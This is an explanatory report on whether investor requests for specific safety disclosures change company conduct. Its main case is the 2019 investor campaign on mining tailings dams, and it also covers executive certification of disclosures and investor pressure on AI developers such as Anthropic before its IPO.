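# Investor requests for specific safety disclosures and whether they change AI developers' conduct

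## What do investors ask for, and what power do they have to get it?

Some investors ask companies in dangerous industries to answer precise safety questions in public. It is unclear whether these requests change what the companies do or only what they publish. In the best-known case, in 2019, the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds asked hundreds of mining companies about each of their tailings dams, which are embankments that hold back mining waste, often as wet slurry. They asked that each company's chief executive or board chair sign the answers.

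Investors now also press AI developers. They use the word "stewardship" for the letters, meetings, votes and public statements by which an investor tries to influence a company it partly owns. Their influence matters if it changes the company's conduct, meaning what it does about safety, such as testing, spending money, or delaying, closing or redesigning something. Additions to the annual report don't count as conduct under this definition.

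### Who the investors are

Pension funds invest for people who will retire decades from now, and the large ones own a little of almost everything. Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance* gives the usual argument for why such a fund should care about AI. Railpen manages more than £34bn for over 350,000 members of British pension schemes, including the railway workers' scheme. It calls itself a universal owner, meaning an investor with holdings so widely spread that it cannot escape economy-wide harm by picking different shares. If one company's accident damages fifty others, a universal owner holds shares in those fifty too, so it has a financial reason to care about harm that the company at fault would never have to pay for.

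Even a large fund can have little power at any one company. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was planning an initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares on the stock market) that it said could value it at $2 trillion, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. If Railpen sold all its holdings and invested the proceeds in Anthropic at that valuation, it would own roughly 2% of the company.

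Asset managers invest other people's money for a fee and often cast the votes that go with it. They hold 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in Britain, according to OECD figures for 2024 in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (2026). They therefore have most of the voting power, but the biggest American managers have used little of it on AI. None of the 25 largest mentions AI in its voting policy, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the American shareholder-advocacy group Majority Action. *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a review of 65 major managers by the consultancy Sodali, describes AI as a core item on the stewardship agenda. However, the review covered position papers and engagement practices as well as voting guidelines, and position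 papers don't commit managers to voting a particular way.

Two other kinds of investor matter for AI because several leading developers grew as private companies. Venture investors buy stakes in such companies and can negotiate contractual rights, such as a board seat, regular financial reports or a veto over a sale. Corporate investors, like Microsoft at OpenAI or Amazon and Google at Anthropic, also sell the developer computing power or build on its models. They probably have more influence over the developer than any pension fund does. But their own products depend on the next model, so they may not use that influence to slow development.

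### What each means costs, and what it can compel

A private letter or meeting takes some staff time and doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Executives talk more freely in private, but outsiders can't check what they said. Investors also get more access to some companies than to others. Majority Action reports that the asset manager Federated Hermes aims its AI meetings at small and medium-sized companies, because these give it more access to management, and concentrates on firms that write application software. Its meetings therefore mostly leave out the companies that train the most capable models.

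A public letter loses investors more goodwill and sometimes causes them political trouble. It can't force the company to act either, but it makes a refusal visible. In May 2026 the comptrollers (chief financial officers) of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, the Californian public pension fund, wrote jointly to the rocket company SpaceX. They objected to the reported plan for who would control it after its IPO, which they described as the most favourable to management ever brought to American markets at such a scale. The three represent more than $1 trillion, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026).

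A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor files for a vote at the annual meeting. Under the American rule as it stood in 2025, an investor who had owned at least $2,000 of shares for at least three years could file a proposal of up to 500 words. Filing is cheap, but legal fees add a good deal to the cost if the company tries to keep the proposal off the ballot. If the proposal reaches the ballot, the filer gets a vote count and usually a written reply from the board. In the United States the result is normally advisory, so a board that loses the vote doesn't have to act on it.

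Few AI proposals have come near that point. Majority Action counted 18 that went to a vote in 2025, of which eight won more than 20% independent support and five more than 30%. Independent support is the share of votes in favor, excluding votes cast by founders and other insiders. Analysts exclude those votes because some companies have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and outsiders own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, so the outsiders lose even if they all vote together. Founders have this kind of control at some of the largest AI companies.

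Voting against the directors responsible takes investors almost no money or effort. Directors dislike it, but it seldom removes anyone, since most board elections have no rival candidate and a board can often keep a member who fails to win a majority. The pension funds that have written AI into their voting policies also act only after harm has occurred. San Francisco's public employees' fund, one of the first two American public funds to adopt such a policy, will generally not vote on AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. It may then oppose directors if poor oversight has done material harm to shareholders. Railpen's policy is wider and includes "egregious social impact", but it also requires harm to have occurred first. These policies may have some value as a deterrent, but they are close to useless for finding out whether a company is safe today.

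A lawsuit, unlike a letter, can force a company to hand over documents or money, but it is slow and expensive. An investor who sues in the United States over what a company said must usually show that it made a false or misleading statement about something material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to decisions to buy or sell shares and held that, for events that may never happen, courts should weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. On that reasoning, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would ruin the company may well be material.

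The reasonable shareholder cares about the value of the shares, so a disaster that kills strangers matters only through the fines, damages and lost customers that follow, and any harm the company doesn't pay for is left out. The *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) from SHARE, a Canadian organisation that advises investors, takes a broader view and distinguishes three kinds of materiality: financial materiality concerns risks to a single asset, systemic materiality concerns risks across sectors or regions, and impact materiality concerns what an investment does to society and the environment. The universal owner's argument rests on systemic materiality, whereas an American securities suit depends on the value of one company's shares.

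Investors' remaining option is to sell, but a listed company gets no money when its shares change hands, so it loses none when an investor leaves. The shares also pass to someone who cares less about the issue, and a fund that tracks an index has little freedom to sell. Investors have more power when a company wants new money, because they can refuse to buy. On 14 October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked him to postpone the IPO until the company had dealt with safety and governance risks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, noted his point that the city's pension funds might become long-term shareholders. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged the underwriter, Morgan Stanley, to postpone the offering, and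 on 10 November it published a letter urging potential buyers to be cautious.

*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how investors see these options. The initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and conducted 60 interviews, with investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Roundtable participants discussed which real-world aims and specific actions investors can pursue, and what would help them do so. Most participants worked on stewardship of listed shares, so the findings apply more to Alphabet or Microsoft than to a developer that is still private. The paper collects practitioners' views on what they can do, which are not evidence that those actions work.

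Thomas Abrams of Principles for Responsible Investment, an international investor network, writes that many investors do not know where to begin on AI. Railpen recommends that they assess their portfolios' exposure to AI, question the priority companies, and consider lobbying policymakers to close the gap between regulation and the technology. Lobbying is a sensible step, but recommending it is also something of an admission that questioning companies may achieve only so much. Climate campaigners have already faced this problem. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026) describes a decade in which people expected investors to lead the economy off fossil fuels through disclosure, targets, stewardship and funding choices, and argues that this idea has run into "fundamental limits".

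### General requests and specific disclosures

Part of investors' weakness is that they often ask for general information. At Apple in 2024, a shareholder proposal for greater transparency about AI won 37.5% of the votes, as Sustainable Investor reported. That is a strong result for an AI proposal, but a company could satisfy such a general request with a long, accurate report that nobody can use. Much of what investors ask of technology companies is similar. One coalition, whose leaders include the asset managers Amundi and Fidelity International, asks for ethical principles, strong governance, an account of how the principles work in practice, and impact assessments. The impact assessments might reveal something, but a competent communications department could produce most of the rest.

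A specific disclosure publicly answers a precise question about a named facility, product or practice, and an outsider could check or contradict the answer. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals for such disclosures at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which ask each company to report the revenue from its AI products and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on what it has spent. An auditor can test a revenue figure, and the next year's figure can contradict it. These proposals are about money, but investors could ask about safety in the same way, as the mining letter did for each dam.

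Specific statements are easier to challenge in court than vague ones. American courts tend to dismiss a statement like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a private claim under the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading half-truths. A company that says nothing, or nothing definite, therefore faces little legal risk of this kind, while one that publishes a precise answer makes a claim that a future plaintiff could try to prove false. That exposure is a good reason for investors to want specific disclosures and for the company's lawyers to advise against them.

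Executive sign-off has a similar effect. The chief executive or board chair signs a disclosure to take responsibility for what it says. This is meant to get someone with power over budgets to read the answer before it goes out, and to make it hard for them to blame a subordinate afterwards.

Investors have some reason to make vaguer requests. Railpen concedes that stewardship staff will rarely be AI experts, and says they bring long experience of how well-governed companies behave. Someone who does not know which test matters may do better to ask who on the board is responsible for testing than to demand the results of the wrong test. A company that gets a precise question also learns exactly which number to improve. These objections to precise requests are fair, but they support getting help with the drafting more than asking for principles.

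### From a request to fewer accidents

For a request to reduce harm, several things have to happen in order:

1. The company answers.
2. The answer is true.
3. Somebody uses it, whether an investor, an insurer, a regulator, a journalist or the company's own managers.
4. Conduct changes.
5. Accidents become rarer.

A long chain of steps can fail more often than it holds, even if each step is likely to hold. If there are five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% figure is made up for illustration and is probably too high.

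Suppose investors ask a chemical company when an engineer last inspected each of its twelve storage tanks. The company publishes a truthful list showing that nine were inspected within the past two years and the other three were last inspected in 2011. A local newspaper prints the list, and the insurer raises the company's premium. The company pays it and leaves the three tanks as they were. The investors can report that the company answered them in full, even though the people living next door are no safer.

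Levine's letter to Anthropic shows how little an early response can mean. Two days after the date of the letter, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relayed a post on X saying that the company had begun communicating with him, with no outcome yet. The post is weak evidence, and even if it is accurate, a private conversation is neither a public answer nor a change in conduct. Al Bayan later reported that Levine had renewed his warning while the company continued preparing to list.

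A request for disclosure can improve safety before investors read the reply. A manager asked to list a company's tanks may have to inspect them, and may be alarmed enough to order repairs. Counting replies would miss this effect. Response rates can therefore understate a campaign's effect as well as overstate it, though overstatement seems more likely because the people who ran the campaign usually write the account of it.

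### What would have happened anyway

When a company changes its conduct after a request, the request may not be the cause. Its effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the request. Researchers can't observe what the company would have done, so they have to estimate it from a comparison.

Suppose companies that received a letter from investors had ten accidents in the year before it and six in the year after, while similar companies that received no letter went from ten to seven. The first group would probably have had three fewer accidents even without the letter, so investors can credit it with preventing only one, not four. This estimate is valid only if accidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount had no letters been sent.

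Investor requests can look more effective than they are for several reasons. Investors tend to write after a disaster, when regulators, insurers and frightened company managers are also acting. A terrible year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does. Investors also choose whom to approach, and a fund manager that picks companies because they are willing to talk, as Federated Hermes partly does, should expect a good success rate even if its meetings achieve nothing. Comparisons can also understate the effect, because companies that have not received a letter may improve because they expect one, which narrows the gap between them and the companies that did.

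It is even harder to tell whether a letter worked when it goes to a whole industry, because there are no similar companies left to compare with. The accidents that matter most are also rare. If a type of disaster happens once in ten years, a few years without one would be expected even if there had been no campaign. Researchers therefore have to look at conduct instead, such as whether somebody inspected the tank and whether they did so because of the letter.

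## What happened when investors asked mining companies about every tailings dam?

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and killed about 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, immediately lost a quarter of its market value, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The collapse had recent precedents. The Mount Polley dam in Canada had failed in 2014, and the Fundão dam, also in Minas Gerais, had failed in 2015.

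### From the collapse to the letter

The Church of England's investing bodies, Sweden's state pension funds and Germany's Union Investment all excluded Vale from their portfolios. But selling their Vale shares did nothing about the thousands of other tailings dams, many of which belonged to companies the same funds still invested in. The campaign's organisers next approached the entire industry. Investors rarely do this, they write in a chapter of the Global Tailings Review's *Towards Zero Harm* (2020), but they had come to see tailings as a problem for the whole mining sector and for everyone who buys from it.

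On 31 January, six days after the collapse, the investors publicly called for a new global safety standard. They wanted people independent of the industry to develop it, and its requirements to depend on how much damage a dam would do if it failed. Engineers writing in The Conversation pointed out that a report commissioned by the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents many of the largest mining companies, had recommended something similar in 2016, after Fundão. This time the ICMM moved quickly, committing itself to a new standard on 26 February, according to *Global Tailings Review at a Glance* (Oberle, Mihaylova and Hackett, 2020). By the end of March it had announced a joint review with Principles for Responsible Investment and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

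Meanwhile, the Church of England Pensions Board and Sweden's Council on Ethics held roundtables in London on 4 March and 1 April. These meetings and the later ones each drew between 60 and 120 people, including bankers, insurers, engineers, regulators, mining executives and representatives of affected communities. The investors concluded that companies mentioned tailings in their risk reports but left out the detail an investor would need. There was no public list of the world's tailings dams, so investors could not tell which companies were responsible for which dams.

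On 5 April, Adam Matthews of the Pensions Board and John Howchin of the Council on Ethics wrote to the board chairs and chief executives of hundreds of listed companies. The Church of England (2019) announced that 96 investors with $10.3 trillion under management supported the request. The coalition later grew to 112 investors with $14 trillion, though the Pensions Board itself had only about £3 billion. The $14 trillion covers everything those investors managed, not just their mining shares, so it is a poor guide to how many votes they could cast at any one company.

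The investors asked each company to publish its answers on its own website within 45 days, signed by the chief executive or board chair. If a company couldn't answer a question, they asked it to explain what it was doing about the gap. They also asked companies to consider how to inform people living near the dams. Twelve days later, Matthews and Howchin (2019) sent a reminder, *Urgent request for information concerning tailings dam management*, extending the deadline to 7 June and offering a spreadsheet to fill in. They also asked companies with no dams to confirm this. The investors warned that they might sell their shares if companies did not provide clear information.

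### Twenty questions about each dam

The investors wrote the 20 questions with independent technical advisers, the ICMM's staff and four mining companies. Many of the questions ask for plain facts, such as a dam's coordinates, its height, who owns it, how much waste it holds and how much it will hold in five years. Others could produce an uncomfortable answer:

- "Is the Dam currently operated or closed as per currently approved design?"
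- "Do you have full and complete relevant engineering records"?
- Has the dam ever "failed to be confirmed or certified as stable, or experienced notable stability concerns"?

Companies had to answer "yes" to the question about stability problems even if an engineer had later certified the dam as stable. This made sense because Vale had held a certificate of stability for the dam that collapsed. The investors also closed a loophole by asking every partner in a joint venture to report its dams, including partners that did not run the mine.

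Nearly all of this fits the definition of a specific disclosure. Anyone with satellite images can check whether a dam is where the company says it is, and a reviewer can contradict a false date for the last independent review. Some of the yes-or-no questions are weaker, because a company with a bad closure plan can truthfully say that it has one. The investors also told companies that a "yes" to the question about stability problems might not mean heightened risk, since the owner might have fixed the problem. That was fair to the companies, but it left readers unable to tell a minor leak from a near failure unless the company volunteered more.

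The investors asked only for information. They did not ask any company to close a dam, strengthen one or stop adding to it.

### How many companies answered

Reports of the campaign give different numbers for how many companies received the request, mostly because the list kept changing. A contractor drew up the original list from standard stock-market categories. It included oil and gas companies, some of which have tailings from tar sands. In April 2019 the list had 683 companies, according to *Investors with $10 trillion in assets pressure miners over tailings safety*. By June it had fallen to 655 because of takeovers and delistings.

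Investors also added 88 small and medium-sized companies that the categories had missed, according to *Lessons from Tailings Facility Data Disclosures* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2020). McEwen Mining, listed in New York and Toronto, reports that the initiative contacted it on 2 August, four months after the original letter. The total reached 726 by October 2019 and 727 by early 2020, then fell to 721 by May 2021, probably through further takeovers and delistings. Adding 88 to 655 gives 743, which is more than any of these totals, so some of the 88 must already have been on the list, or other companies must have left it.

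The table shows the replies over two years. The March 2020 figures come from Franks and colleagues, and the others come from the Church of England's updates of June 2019, October 2019 and May 2021.

| Date | Companies contacted | Companies that replied | Share of companies | Share of the listed mining industry by market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 655 | 202 | 31% | 50% |
| October 2019 | 726 | 310 | 43% | 69% |
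| March 2020 | 727 | 339 | 47% | 83% |
| May 2021 | 721 | 341 | 47% | 86% |

Most of the replies arrived within a year. After the June deadline, the investors named a lead contact for companies that had not disclosed, and Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, coordinated the pressure on those companies. The number of replies rose by 137 between June 2019 and March 2020, and by two over the next fourteen months. Some of the companies behind the first increase might simply have been late, and others had only just joined the list.

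By May 2021, 341 of the 721 companies had replied. Of these, 188 had no tailings dams, 114 had dams and disclosed them in full, and 39 had not published their answers or had asked for more time. The campaign established that 197 of the 380 companies that had not replied had no relevant dams, but the status of the other 183 was unknown.

The campaign's success rate depends on which companies are counted. The campaign could report that 47% of the companies it contacted had replied, or that companies making up 86% of the industry by value had done so. But more than half of the replies came from companies with nothing to disclose. Leaving out the 385 companies known to have no dams, 114 of the remaining 336 made a full disclosure, or 34%. This is the lowest fair estimate, since some of the 183 companies that didn't reply presumably had no dams either. If none of them had any, the rate would be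 114 out of 153, or 75%.

The figure based on market value is high because a few very large companies account for much of the industry's value, and nearly all of them answered. All 23 listed members of the ICMM replied. The figure also includes companies that replied without publicly disclosing. In March 2020, companies that had replied made up 83% of the industry's market value, while those that had publicly disclosed made up 60%.

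*Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021) counted 725 active dams in the disclosures and estimated that the world has about 3,400. On that estimate, the campaign obtained answers about 21% of them. The scores above don't measure this share, which is about a quarter of the headline figure and is probably the most relevant number for someone who lives below a dam.

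Still, the letter almost certainly caused most of the disclosure that did happen. Mining companies had not published this kind of information in a consistent form after Mount Polley or Fundão. In 2019 more than a hundred of them did so in the investors' format, and McEwen Mining published its table, with a letter from its chief executive, after the investors contacted it. Brumadinho made companies more willing to answer, but it is unlikely that they would all have answered the same 20 questions without the letter.

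### What the answers revealed

In January 2020, just before the disaster's first anniversary, the Norwegian foundation GRID-Arendal put the answers into the Global Tailings Portal, a free public database that now covers more than 1,800 dams. Three research teams compiled the disclosures separately and compared their results. They then sent the compiled data back to the companies, which checked 86% of the entries. These checks were good at catching copying errors but not false answers, because the companies were checking their own statements.

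After removing duplicates, Franks and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,743 dams belonging to 107 companies. Matthews and Howchin co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside evaluation of their campaign, but the data are public, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

The paper's best-known finding is that companies reported that 10% of the dams had had a stability problem at some point. Its finding about construction methods is more useful. A mining company usually raises a tailings dam in stages as the waste accumulates. In upstream construction, each new stage sits partly on the waste already behind the dam. In downstream construction, the wall grows outwards onto firm ground, which takes more material and space. Engineers knew that upstream dams accounted for more of the recorded failures, but they didn't know how many dams of each type existed, so upstream dams might have accounted for more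 failures only because there were more of them.

The disclosures provide decent evidence against the industry's view that upstream dams are safe enough if the owner is careful, although the evidence concerns reported problems and not collapses. Companies reported stability problems at 18.3% of active upstream dams, about twice the rate for downstream dams and six times the rate for dry stacks, where the operator removes much of the water from the waste. Age, height, volume, earthquake hazard, wind and rainfall explained only a small part of the difference, and the higher rate persisted in countries with strong governance.

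The companies also disclosed gaps in their knowledge of the dams. They lacked complete engineering records for 257 of them (15%). For 501 (29%), nobody had formally analysed how a catastrophic failure would affect the people and land downstream, and 137 of those dams were still active. Earthworks, an American campaign group, cited the paper as evidence for its headline, *Safety measures continue to lag as mine waste piles up*.

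The 10% figure may well be too low. Franks and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies have an incentive not to report past problems, and that careless companies may be the least likely to reply. Some dams are also missing because they failed and no longer exist. A company that monitors its dams closely will find more problems than one that doesn't, so an honest and careful operator can look worse in the data. Hazard ratings are also hard to compare because the companies used 62 different classification schemes.

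### The global standard and who adopted it

The joint review published the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. It contains 77 requirements under 15 principles, and companies that adopt it must also publish information about their dams. The campaign deserves some credit for the standard, which its supporters often present as one of its achievements. The organisers had called for a standard before the ICMM committed to one, and they represented investors in the review. But the letter itself cannot have started the process, because the ICMM had made its commitment more than five weeks earlier. In its announcement, the Church of England described the letter as distinct from the review.

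ICMM members promised that all their dams would meet the standard by August 2025, with an earlier deadline of August 2023 for those that would do the most damage if they failed, regardless of how likely they were to fail. The standard was voluntary for the rest of the industry, so investors tried to recruit other companies. According to the Church of England, the initiative wrote to more than 300 mining companies in December 2020 to ask when they would adopt the standard.

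In January 2022 the Pensions Board published the companies' answers. The Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings* (2022) reports that 79 companies had committed to the standard or were assessing themselves against it, while 183 had not confirmed either way. The Board said it would vote against the chairs of those 183 companies and encouraged other investors to consider doing the same. Some members of the coalition used the list to decide their votes in 2022 and 2023.

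By January 2024, 77 companies, accounting for 52% of the listed industry's value, had made a firm commitment to the standard. Another 36 were reviewing it or applying a similar Canadian one. According to the Church of England (2024), 126 companies had given no formal response or were using another standard. *Investor coalition announces plan to challenge mining firms over tailings dam safety* (Denina and Jessop, Reuters, 2024) reported that investors might vote against management at companies that had not committed.

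The investors do not deserve credit for all 77 commitments, because 24 came from ICMM members, which had committed as soon as the standard came out. The investors concentrated on persuading companies outside the ICMM, and 53 of these had committed by 2024. Those 53 make up 24% of the 220 non-members on the list and about 22% of the non-members' combined market value.

Even the 53 are an upper limit on how many companies joined because of the investors, since some would have joined anyway. Anglo Asian, a copper and silver miner in Azerbaijan, signed up in January 2024, just as the investors were renewing their pressure. But *Can investor action speed up compliance with tailings safety standards?* (Farmer, 2024) quotes its spokesperson as saying that the company had "always had the ambition" to do so and had needed time to study the requirements. A company may prefer to say this rather than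 admit that shareholders pushed it, so the statement doesn't show whether the investors influenced the decision.

### Whether the dams became safer

Conforming to the standard is better evidence of a company's conduct than committing to it, because conformance requires work such as analysing how a dam might break and bringing in outside reviewers. The ICMM's members have made real progress towards conformance but have missed both of their deadlines. Mining Weekly reported before August 2023 that the ICMM already expected some members to fall short.

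By August 2025, 67% of the members' 836 dams fully met the standard and the rest met it partially, according to Dodgson in *ICMM publishes report on members' collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM*. The figure was just over 80% for the dams whose failure would do the most damage, even though their deadline had passed two years earlier.

Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* (2025) gives the ICMM's reasons, which include a worldwide shortage of tailings engineers and missing records for older dams. Partial conformance does not always mean that a dam is weak, because nearly half of the requirements concern relations with communities, including emergency plans that companies must agree with local authorities. The rate ranged from 83% in South America to 47% in Europe. South America's higher rate may be partly due to Brumadinho, or to what Brazilian regulators did afterwards.

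These figures come from the companies' own disclosures. When Farmer wrote in March 2024, no organisation oversaw compliance with the standard. In January 2025, the three bodies behind the review founded the Global Tailings Management Institute, which UNEP describes as responsible for overseeing independent audits and certifying dams. The institute was so new that its auditors are unlikely to have checked much of what companies reported that August.

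Aidan Davy, the ICMM's chief operating officer, told Farmer that the standard had led to "transformative improvements in engineering, management, governance and monitoring". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable for large companies, which have spent several years and a good deal of money on this. Erica Schoenberger, an emerita professor at Johns Hopkins University, was much less impressed, saying that the staff who have to carry out the rules are "horrifyingly under-resourced". She wanted governments to require much larger financial guarantees from mining companies, so that a failure would cost them heavily.

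There is much less evidence about individual dams. The Church of England's progress reports count replies and commitments, but not the dams that owners closed, drained or buttressed (supported by piling rock or earth against the outer face) because of the letter. In 2019 investors told Reuters that many dams would have to be forcibly closed, but this was a prediction.

If investors asked the 20 questions again, researchers could test whether companies had changed their dams. Companies gave the date of each dam's last independent review, its status and its planned volume, so researchers could count how many dams had a newer review, how many had closed and how many held less waste than planned. They could also compare companies that answered the first time with those that did not, though companies willing to answer were probably better run to begin with. Franks and colleagues expressed hope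 for future rounds, but they analyzed only one, so they could not show whether anybody changed the dams.

Even a large number of closures might not be due to the investors' letter. Brazil banned upstream dams in 2019, so owners there had a legal reason to act regardless of the letter. The industry was also already moving away from the method. Upstream dams made up 85% of new dams in the 1920s and only 19% in the 2010s, so a further fall after 2019 would partly continue that trend.

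Insurers could also have had an effect. Senior representatives of major insurers and banks attended the investors' summit in October 2019, where they reviewed the disclosures. If an insurer then raised the premium on a badly documented dam, the owner would have had a good reason to fix it. The letter would have been partly responsible, because it produced the information, but no public record shows whether or how often this happened.

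The letter's effect is hardest to separate from that of the disaster itself. Many large mining companies would have reviewed their dams that spring without any prompting, and the ICMM's members were also under pressure to do so from their industry body and, in some cases, new laws. The letter's contribution is therefore hardest to judge for the members that improved most.

Failure rates would be the final test of the campaign, but so far they provide little evidence. The Pensions Board counted 12 further collapses of tailings or waste facilities in the three years after Brumadinho. Three of them killed people, including one in Myanmar that killed 126. The Board gave no comparable count for earlier years, and even with one, a change would be hard to detect. If 12 were the normal number for three years and failures were independent, chance alone would produce anything from 6 to 19 in about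 95% of three-year periods, so a campaign could halve the number of failures without the drop showing clearly in the figures.

Researchers cannot calculate a proper rate from the disclosures either. *Climate Change is Rewriting the Hydroclimatic Operating Envelope of Mines*, a later study that reused them, notes that the disclosed dams and the dams in historical failure records are different populations. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many dams of the kind in those records existed. Better practice may also take years to reduce the number of collapses because, as the engineers in The Conversation explained, the faults that bring down a tailings dam can build up over decades. The trade magazine Modern Mining (2026) concluded from the failures of 2025 that companies were not putting the standard into practice fast enough to keep up with the risks. That worry is reasonable, but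 one bad year is not enough to judge whether the standard works.

There is good evidence that the letter changed what companies published, but its effect on what they did is unproven. Because hundreds of senior executives had to find out what their companies owned, the letter probably caused some repairs and reviews, but nobody has shown how many.

### The dams that nobody answered for

The campaign worked best on companies that were large, listed and sensitive to Western shareholders' opinions. Most Chinese and Indian miners provided no information. Coal India and Metallurgical Corporation of China, both state-controlled, told Reuters they had never received the request. Baotou Iron & Steel, which owns a tailings dam about 11 kilometres long in northern China, did not reply to the investors or to Reuters. Pension funds in London and Stockholm have very little leverage over a company that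 is mostly owned by a state.

Another gap was among small companies, which have less money and fewer engineers, and attract less attention if they stay silent. By 2024 the investors said that most of the companies that had not committed to the standard were smaller ones. A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its dams are. If a small company with one badly built dam above a village doesn't respond, a response rate weighted by market value hardly changes.

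Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster* (2020) that boards learn little from shareholders who hold them to account only after a major accident, because such accidents are rare within any one company. Despite its gaps, the 2019 request improved on this, at least for companies other than Vale, because it concerned dams that were still standing.

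Disclosure before an accident helps only if the dam is on the list, and a chief executive's signature does not guarantee that no dams were left out. In August 2021 a dam failed at a joint venture, and Matthews (2021) said it appeared that not all companies had disclosed the dams in their joint ventures, although investors had specifically asked them to. He called on all the companies to check their answers again.

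Other dams have no owner for investors to write to. In September 2022 a dam collapsed at an old mining site in Jagersfontein, South Africa, and killed two people. In Mining Weekly's *Global Tailings Summit in January will seek to address global tailings safety*, Matthews acknowledged that neither the standard nor the planned institute will affect the many dams that companies have lost or abandoned. Investors can't vote against a company's chair over these dams, but they can urge governments to deal with them.

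The campaign's organisers seem to have reached the same conclusion about where the missing information is. By January 2024 they were helping to build a single public registry of tailings dams, largely from records that regulators had agreed to share. It already listed more than 14,000 facilities in 77 countries, about eight times as many as the companies had disclosed in response to the letter.

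## Does an executive's signature make a safety disclosure more reliable?

The mining investors asked each company's chief executive or board chair to sign its answers, hoping this would make them more accurate. No one seems to have tested this directly for safety disclosures. The closest evidence comes from financial reporting, where American law has required the heads of listed companies to certify their accounts since 2002.

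### How a signature could work

A signature can expose the signer to punishment for a false statement. This deters lying only if the law penalises the false statement, somebody is likely to discover it, and the signer expects to bear the penalty personally. False statements about safety can be particularly hard to discover. False financial accounts tend to be exposed when the company runs out of cash, but a false statement about a dam may go unnoticed until the dam fails. Suppose a neglected dam has a 2% chance of failing each year, and the executive who called it safe expects to stay for five years. The chance that a failure exposes the lie in that time is only about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

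Signing can also make the signer look for evidence. A chief executive who has never visited a dam will want a written assurance from the manager who runs it, and that manager will want one from the site engineer. These internal statements, called sub-certifications, help only if the people at the bottom of the chain know the facts and can report bad news without losing their jobs.

After an accident, the signature may make it harder for the executive to claim that nobody told them, depending on the wording. An executive who signs "to the best of my knowledge" can still plead ignorance, so the signer must also state that they took reasonable steps to find out. Sub-certifications are a further problem because an executive who has signed assurances from subordinates can plausibly claim to have relied on them.

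Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, based on their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They must also certify that they are responsible for procedures that bring important information to them, and that they have evaluated those procedures. Section 906 makes a knowingly false certification a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, or twenty if it is wilful.

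Even so, executives who sign can still claim ignorance. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, certified its accounts in August 2002. The company had overstated its profits by more than $2 billion over several years, and five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

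An executive who signs a voluntary letter to investors risks much less than one who signs a certification required by statute. The letter is not sworn, and signing a false one carries no special criminal penalty. No statute sets its wording, so it may be unclear what the executive is vouching for. American anti-fraud law still applies to what a listed company tells investors, whether or not anyone signs it, and some AI laws now penalise false safety statements. A signature does make it easier to sue the executive personally, because it is good evidence that the executive had ultimate authority over the statement. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with that authority "makes" a statement under the main anti-fraud rule. But most of the value of signing probably comes from the checking the executive does first.

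### How investors reacted to the first certifications

Before the Act took effect, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, ran something close to an experiment. On 27 June 2002 it ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate. Anyone who couldn't do so had to explain why, also under oath. Most of the companies had until 14 August.

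If investors learned something from a certification, the company's share price should have moved when the certification became public. Researchers test this by calculating an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's price change that the wider market's movement doesn't explain. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

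In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant price reaction for the companies that certified or for those that didn't. In *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007), Haslem attributed this to the market having "already sorted out which were good or bad". He concluded that certification imposed costs without much benefit.

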